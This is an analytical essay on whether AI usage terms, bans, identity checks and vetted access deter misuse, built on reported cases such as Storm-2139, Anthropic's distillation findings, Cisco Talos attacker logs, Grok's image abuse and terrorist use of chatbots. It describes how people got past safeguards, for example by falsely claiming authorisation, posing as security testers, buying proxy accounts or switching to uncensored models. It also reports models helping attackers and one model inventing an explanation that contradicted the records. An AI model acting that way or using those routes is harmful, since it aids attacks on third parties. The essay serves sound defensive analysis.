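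Usage licences mostly affect people who obey them. One OpenRAIL licence forbids using a model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, and a hospital's lawyers will take that restriction seriously. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to outlaw harmful uses directly, because a statute binds everyone.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

Defenders of usage terms can argue that the terms at least give a developer grounds to close an account or sue. Henderson and Lemley wrote in a 2024 article that they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce such terms. In December of that year, Microsoft filed a lawsuit that came close to this kind of enforcement.

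Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the defendants as part of a network it calls Storm-2139. They got into AI services with customers' credentials left exposed online, altered what the services would do, and resold the access. Buyers also received detailed instructions for making prohibited material, including sexual images of celebrities. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, places the developers of the network's tools in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

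A federal court in Virginia issued a restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website connected to the network. The Record reports that after the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, some members blamed one another, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft also said it was preparing to refer members to the police in several countries. Neither the injunction nor a planned referral is a final judgment against anyone.

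The lawsuit shows that a developer can disrupt a business that sells access to models with their safeguards bypassed. Sellers need a website where customers can find them, and a US court can order its seizure even if the owner lives in Iran. A lone user has no such website to seize. The case is also a poor test of Henderson and Lemley's argument, because Microsoft accused the defendants of using stolen credentials, which the law forbids whatever the terms of use say.

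### A second account in Tumbler Ridge

A developer can close an account without going to court, which is quicker than a lawsuit. But the banned person still has internet access and may come back.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after its misuse detection systems flagged the account. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff considered telling the police but decided not to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to the Canadian police, she killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself in February 2026.

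The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded a ChatGPT ban by using a second account. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the account only after police released her name. She had somehow got around the systems meant to stop banned users from returning.

Her second account shows that the ban failed to keep her out, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT helped her plan anything. OpenAI could apparently match the account to her once it had a reason to search for her name, so the difficulty was making the connection without one. Closing an account also means that the developer can no longer monitor someone it was worried about, unless it recognises them when they return. When a person may be planning violence, whether the developer calls the police probably matters more than the ban.

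OpenAI has since promised, in a letter to Canada's AI minister, to get better at detecting people who evade its safeguards, to focus on the most dangerous of them, and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police (The Canadian Press, 2026).

### Twenty thousand accounts at once

Some organisations expect bans and plan for them. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) it accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says the companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

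| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of several types |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours |

The companies bought access from proxy services, which resell access to AI models through large numbers of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

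These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and it uses them to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI also complained to a US congressional committee that DeepSeek's staff had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each. Requests made for distillation look innocent one at a time. Anthropic's example is a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A request about nerve agents would trigger a filter much sooner, so the average doesn't show how many dangerous answers a would-be poisoner could get before a ban.

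The proxy services are more worrying for misuse than the distillation. They already serve other customers, so a person with no technical skill may be able to buy access despite a ban or a regional block. Tracing the traffic would also be less useful against someone who needs only forty answers, because so few requests would leave very little evidence. Anthropic linked some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, but it had far more evidence to work with in both cases.

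How much a ban deters people depends mainly on the price of a new account. In the earlier invented example, an attacker had a 17 per cent chance of success before losing his account. With 20 accounts, his chance would be 97 per cent, and on average he would need about six. If each account cost $1, he would spend about $6. If each required a different person's identity, at $200 each, he would spend about $1,200 and would probably have to get the identities from other criminals. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts most often used.

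### Proving who you are

OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company also occasionally asks ordinary ChatGPT users for a copy of a government-issued ID and can't make exceptions. For organisations that build on its models, OpenAI also compares the ID photograph with a selfie. But most customers of AI companies have never gone through such thorough checks, which is why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June 2026.

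Developers keep their strictest checks for versions of a model that refuse less. OpenAI's programme for security work began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, which has two levels. According to OpenAI's help page, people approved for Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its normal safeguards for them. They need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals from Astra. Organisations at the Red level can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but need separate approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's three levels of access for security teams work similarly.

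Individuals who want to join need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that confirms the account holder is the one logging in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check includes the "know your customer" screening that banks use. Organisations apply separately and must explain how they plan to use the models. All users must work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

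The security key makes an approved account harder to steal, which is a sensible precaution after Storm-2139, but it does nothing to screen out applicants with bad intentions. Software instead connects to a model with an API key, which works much like a password, and anyone who finds the key can copy it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore also requires customers to connect from internet addresses on an approved list, so a thief with only the key should be unable to use the model.

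Vetted access also gives customers a much stronger reason to follow usage terms than an anonymous user of a free chatbot has. OpenAI knows who the customer is, and the customer has knowingly signed a contract. Under terms published by OpenAI, a vetted organisation must cover the company's costs if someone uses its access in violation of the agreement and a third party makes a claim, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A security firm with assets and a reputation therefore has good reason to watch its own staff.

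A malicious insider could pass an identity check, because it doesn't reveal what he plans to do, though he would know that the police could find him. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse." Some safeguards still apply to approved users, and OpenAI may block requests that look high-risk or too ambiguous.

### Outsiders with Mythos Preview

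Anthropic allowed only selected organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview, a stricter restriction than Daybreak's, but it failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using the model since Anthropic announced its limited release two weeks earlier. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

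The group gained access to the model without needing to jailbreak anything. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. It still had access when the story appeared.

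Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside vendors' systems. That wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company learned of the problem from journalists. If so, its monitoring missed two weeks of regular use of a model it considered too dangerous to sell. It was luck that the group apparently meant no harm, because a ransomware gang with the same contractor could have got in the same way.

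Every approved organisation adds employees and contractors who might share access or lose control of it. Suppose 50 organisations each give 100 people access, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak is then 39 per cent. With 200 organisations, roughly the number in Project Glasswing after its June expansion, it rises to 86 per cent. The figures for people and leaks are invented, but they illustrate why a developer has to detect when the wrong person is using the model, even if it chooses its partners well.

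The restriction still kept out nearly everyone who could have used the model after a public release. A resentful novice doesn't usually know a contractor at an AI company, and a handful of intruders is a much smaller risk than millions of customers.

### Who is slowed and who is excluded

The judgements in this table follow from the cases above, and nobody has measured them directly.

| Measure | Slows most | Slows least | Main cost |
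|---|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Companies with a reputation or money to lose | Anonymous users and anyone with a copy of the weights | Honest users give up useful work that the terms forbid |
| Bans | Novices who don't think of returning or can't do so | People who buy access through a proxy service | Innocent users lose accounts and saved work |
| Identity checks | People who fear the police, and sellers who need many accounts | Users of stolen accounts or borrowed identities | Users hand over sensitive documents |
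| Vetted access | Almost everyone outside the approved group | Insiders and their friends | Legitimate defenders without the right papers or employer |

Usage terms can also discourage people who look for weaknesses in order to report them. Henderson and Lemley describe developers using their terms to intimidate them. While researchers were testing whether its model infringed copyright, for instance, the image company Midjourney threatened to pursue users whose infringement cost it money. It removed the threat after the researchers objected.

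Wrongful bans are hard to count because the public doesn't know why a developer closed an account. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* relays complaints from November 2026 by people who said they had lost access and, in some cases, their saved chats. Nobody has verified these reports, and some of the users may have broken OpenAI's rules.

Daybreak's exclusions are easier to document. OpenAI rejects anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18, and the programme is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed check or tell the applicant what went wrong. Individuals who lose their only security key also risk losing their approval. After fixing a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue users' access, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. A security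 analyst who received that message during an attack would have been in much the same position as Hugging Face's staff in July.

Checking everyone's identity would make bans harder to evade, but anyone who wanted help with an essay or a medical worry would have to show a passport or driving licence. Some would reasonably refuse, since a store of identity documents linked to private conversations would be valuable to thieves and governments. OpenAI limits this burden by reserving its strictest checks for people who want fewer safeguards. However, the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case was on ChatGPT, the ordinary consumer service, where a returning user faces much lighter checks.

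## What records of real misuse show

Records of real misuse can show whether a refusal made attackers stop, and sometimes whether they went on to harm anyone. These attackers want the result itself, while the red-teamers companies pay to imitate them stop when the test ends.

### Logs from attackers' machines

Some of the most direct records are prompt logs that attackers accidentally left exposed online. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save these logs on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos, the security group that published Bianco's article, collected the exposed logs. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported the findings in August, and Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* gives the details.

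The attackers used AI to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and look for flaws in other people's systems. Talos calls its collection significant but doesn't give its size or an overall refusal rate. Its main finding is that most attackers, on every platform, got the models to help without sophisticated techniques. Usually they claimed to own the system or to have permission to test it, and the model helped without requiring proof.

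The outcomes varied more than that finding suggests.

| Attacker | What the safeguards did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator building a tool to flood websites with traffic | The model helped at first, then objected repeatedly | The basic tool already existed, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions |
| Spanish-speaking thief of cryptocurrency and passwords | The model refused | The attacker switched to an uncensored model and copied a database of over 1,300 users |
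| French-speaking password thief | Unknown, because no conversation survived | The attacker scanned 9,180 machines and took data from 54 |
| Brazilian Portuguese-speaking tester | The model refused some attacks and helped with others | About 1.9 million password guesses produced no login |
| Chinese-speaking operator | The model accepted a false account of the work's purpose | The operator reached recordings from live cameras but failed to take over a server |
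| Group with an automated attack system, Hephaestus | Little or no sign of refusals | The group broke into several targets, mostly in Southeast Asia |

In the first case, the model eventually recognised the problem and kept objecting, but by then it had supplied the basic tool. The operator still needed help to fix the tool and had to argue for every repair, so the late refusals had some value. In another case, a model told the owner of a bulk email business that his plan was close to phishing. When he replied that the addresses belonged to his own former users, the model accepted this without evidence and invented an explanation for the records that contradicted him.

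Some refusals held. One model told a would-be bug hunter that testing a company's systems without authorisation was illegal, and asked for proof of permission. It also refused to change data on a live system. But at other times the same person got further by repeating that the work was legitimate.

These logs seem to conflict with Campbell and colleagues' finding that models refused student defenders more often when the students claimed to be authorised, but the two studies measured different things. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals of single requests to 2024 models, whereas Talos looked at people who used newer coding tools, many of whom kept asking. Both studies suggest that an unverified claim of authorisation is a poor basis for deciding whether to help. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but he sympathised with models that "have to actually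 support people that do vulnerability research for a living."

In these logs, novices could build tools that technically worked but struggled to improve them or use them effectively, while skilled attackers built automated systems for breaking into networks and finding previously unknown flaws. The novices' lack of skill seems to have limited them more than the safeguards did. Lack of skill is a less reliable protection, since better models will need less help from the user.

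Finding AI on an attacker's machine doesn't prove that AI made the attack possible. Talos recovered a Turkish speaker's AI conversations along with software that had secretly mined cryptocurrency on up to 582 other computers. The conversations concerned server maintenance and other development work, and nothing in them linked AI to the mining software. How much AI added to this person's capabilities is unknown, and it may have added nothing.

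Axios adds that some attackers appeared to use AI accounts they had stolen from companies. Banning a stolen account closes it for the victim, and the attacker can move on to another.

### What developers caught, and how late

Developers can see use of their models that never appears in an exposed log. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group the company linked to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. It got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests, much like the people in the Talos logs.

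Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation on its own. That figure does not measure how much more the group achieved than it could have with its own staff and older tools. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic therefore detected the campaign too late for some victims but possibly in time for others. National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with governments and other companies. Anthropic also added new filters and updated its detection systems. Notifying the victims may have helped more than banning the accounts, because a victim who knows about an intrusion can block it even if the attacker switches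 to another model.

A state-backed group can easily replace a lost account and can also use other companies' models. Google describes a suspected China-linked group that used Gemini to research targets, prepare phishing, move through a victim's network and extract data.

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers a broader set of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud, work on conventional weapons and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case.

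Apart from one distillation case, none of the cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. This may be partly because Fable has stricter safeguards, but it may also be because Fable had been on the market only a short time and few people had access to the Mythos models. People misusing older Claude models had many more months to be noticed.

The biology cases are harder to judge. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reports five cases in which users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Some may have been doing gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The work could have supported weapons development, but that doesn't prove the users wanted a weapon. If some were legitimate scientists in blocked countries, banning them prevented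 less harm than the description suggests.

OpenAI's October 2026 report on influence operations is clearer about what happened before the bans. The Record reports that one Russian group ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know who was behind it. The group used ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents, and some of its claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. An Iranian group invented seven journalists, whose bylines appeared on nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Its AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

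The more successful parts of both campaigns relied on an office with real employees, or on editors willing to publish a stranger's articles, as well as a model. When OpenAI banned the accounts, the operators lost a writing tool but not necessarily those contacts, and the ban could not remove articles already published. A ban would do more damage to an operation that depended entirely on mass-produced text, but on this evidence such operations were already less effective.

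### Grok's image editing before and after the restrictions

In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs posted there. Grok had no safeguards to prevent this, and it published many of the results on X, which made the misuse unusually public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

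On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers. Several days later it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The Center's estimate covers the days before these restrictions, so it provides a baseline but doesn't measure how far the abuse fell afterwards.

Reuters tested Grok after the second change. It reported that Grok's public account no longer produced images in such large numbers, but the chatbot still sexualised photographs in response to most of the reporters' requests, even when they said the person pictured had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kind of request.

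The restrictions therefore seem to have reduced public abuse much more than they reduced what Grok would do for someone who asked privately. That reduction was worthwhile because a public reply humiliates the person in front of an audience and shows other users what they could ask for, so many people who joined in were probably copying what they had just seen. But someone determined to make an image of a particular woman could easily use the same company's model through a different route.

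These accounts don't show how many people took that route. A fall in public images could mean that people gave up, moved to Grok's private chatbot, or went to one of the many websites that make such images. Measuring displacement would require following the same users across services, or at least counting images on all of them before and after the change.

### Whether refused users switched models

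In the clearest switch between models in the Talos logs, the Spanish speaker argued for a long time with a model that refused, then turned to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. Because s was 1 in this case, the formula for people stopped gives zero, even though the first model's safeguards blocked the attacker.

Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, a newsletter about the safety penalty, describes attackers as freely using unconstrained models. But Axios reports that the hackers in Talos' own logs mostly used closed models, which have safeguards, and Talos describes only one who abandoned a censored model for an uncensored one. Most of these attackers had no reason to switch, because claiming to have permission got them what they wanted from the model they already had. The logs are therefore poor evidence that switching is difficult, and they might have contained many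 more switches if closed models had refused more firmly.

Organised groups already seem to treat models as interchangeable. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, in 2025 and 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes 57 interviews with 27 people, who named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the group's tools. They said both of Boko Haram's main factions used AI to plan attacks, maintain weapons and design explosives. One told Juelich they used it "a lot", according to ADF Magazine.

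The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that both factions had set up special AI units, and that the Islamic State had reportedly offered training in getting past safeguards since 2023. Daniel Byman, a terrorism researcher at Georgetown University, said terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" AI systems to avoid guardrails, according to a New York Times article quoted by skybrian.

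Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, takes the Cambridge study to show that terrorist groups can easily bypass all the chatbots' guardrails. In Juelich's own words, quoted by ADF Magazine, users got around "some safeguards." The difference matters because a group that gets help maintaining a rifle may still fail to get help with a chemical weapon. The interviews also can't establish how many more people the group killed because of AI. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and few people can say how well a bomb would have worked without a chatbot's advice.

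Other research suggests that a person refused by one model could easily find another that would help. ICCT cites a test by Tech Against Terrorism in which about a third of 27 models gave useful answers to terrorism-related requests. At that rate, a person refused by one model would need to try only a few others, on average, before finding one that helped. Timm and colleagues also warn that people could shop around in this way. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper counts about 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Many of these are probably weak or near-copies of one another, so the count is better evidence of how easy removal is than of how much dangerous help is available.

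Switching sets an attacker back when the alternative is worse at the task. A group that wants a message translated loses almost nothing by using an older open model, but one that wants to find new flaws in well-defended software may lose a great deal. None of these records includes a comparison of the quality of results before and after people switched, so it's unclear whether safeguards reduced the harm or only moved it elsewhere.

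### Cases that leave no record

Records of misuse leave out most of the people whom safeguards may have stopped, and include many for whom safeguards failed at least once. If someone asks for help with a poison, is refused and gives up, the log contains only one blocked question. Researchers may never recover that log, and would have little reason to study it.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model for harmful help. The safeguards lead 600 of them to give up. Another 250 find the same help elsewhere, and 150 get past the safeguards. The developer notices 60 of those 150, bans them and publishes the six most striking cases. In all six, the safeguards failed at first. Now suppose instead that only 60 people gave up and 790 found help elsewhere, while the same 150 got past the safeguards. The developer would publish the same six cases, although its safeguards had stopped a tenth as many people.

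The developer's report also omits the other 90 people who got past the safeguards, which makes the developer's monitoring look better than it is.

Anthropic acknowledges some of this selection. An Associated Press report carried by WDBO quotes the company as saying that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. But it chose those accounts from a larger set of banned ones because they had enough detail to analyse. Long operations leave more detail than brief exchanges, so the sample may overstate how advanced the typical misuser is.

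Developers may also choose which cases to publish in order to warn defenders, reassure customers or support a policy they favour, and embarrassing cases are easier to leave out. NTI's David Stiefel praised Anthropic's September report for its transparency, and outsiders do know more because of it. They would learn more if developers also published the total number of bans, how long each account had been active before its ban, and how many banned users returned.

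The other records have different gaps. Talos could only study attackers careless enough to expose their logs, and more careful criminals may be better at getting past safeguards or may avoid hosted models. Juelich could only interview people who had left Boko Haram. Both records are still valuable because they didn't depend on a developer noticing the misuse, and they suggest that much misuse went undetected or continued for a long time.

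Police investigations are another source of evidence. ICCT analysed twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which people had used chatbots. Such cases are unusually informative about individuals because investigators who seize a suspect's phone can read the questions the chatbot refused as well as those it answered. But police mostly investigate people who kept going, and are unlikely to find a plotter who lost interest after a refusal. The share of plots in which a chatbot helped is therefore not the chance that safeguards fail.

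A developer could get a better estimate by introducing a stricter filter for a random half of its accounts and comparing what the two groups did over the following months. Even then, it would see only its own service, so it could not tell which of the people who left had given up and which had gone elsewhere. It would also have to justify leaving the other half with the weaker filter, which it probably could not do if the filter was meant to block help with biological weapons.

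### How a first major attack might happen

No record described so far involves a chemical, biological or cyber attack on the scale that developers fear most. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Juelich and others, tries to learn from such an attack before it happens. The paper, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute, and makes nine falsifiable predictions.

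Casper explained part of the reasoning in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026). The paper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is similar to thresholds in some laws on advanced AI. Casper expects that the attacker in such an event will probably have used either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

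If he is right, the overall danger depends less on the strongest safeguards than on the weakest ones on a sufficiently capable model. A company that spends heavily on filters may keep its own model from being used in an attack without preventing the attack. The most useful improvement would then be to raise the worst-protected capable models to the level of the best. That would also lower s for every other developer. For open-weight models, this has to happen before release.

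The prediction is hard to test because, after an attack, almost everyone will call the model's safeguards poor simply because they failed. A real test would require someone to rate the safeguards beforehand, as FAR.AI did in its July comparison. The prediction also covers every model except closed ones with good safeguards, so it could come true just because those are a minority.

The paper concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical attacks because developers and government institutes mainly assess those dangers. Most of the violence in the records of real misuse is more conventional. Former Boko Haram members talked about explosives and tactics. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that in November the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. An article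 in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about the same priority as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts to do so.

Refusals withhold less of what an attacker needs for a conventional attack, because much of the necessary information is already available. But conventional attacks are more common, and a large bombing could pass the Belfer Center's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries without any advanced science. A developer that protects only against the rarest weapons could therefore rate its own safeguards as excellent and still contribute to an attack of that size.

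*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats?*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the threats expected from AI remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones. This is a good reason to doubt that the next attack will involve an engineered virus, but a weaker reason to doubt that terrorists will use chatbots, which are cheap and easy to adapt. Former Boko Haram members say they used chatbots a lot.

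An attack with a closed model that had done well in independent tests would be strong evidence against both Casper's prediction and the case for layered safeguards. An attack with an open-weight model would be little evidence of whether those safeguards work, because the attacker would never have had to get past them.
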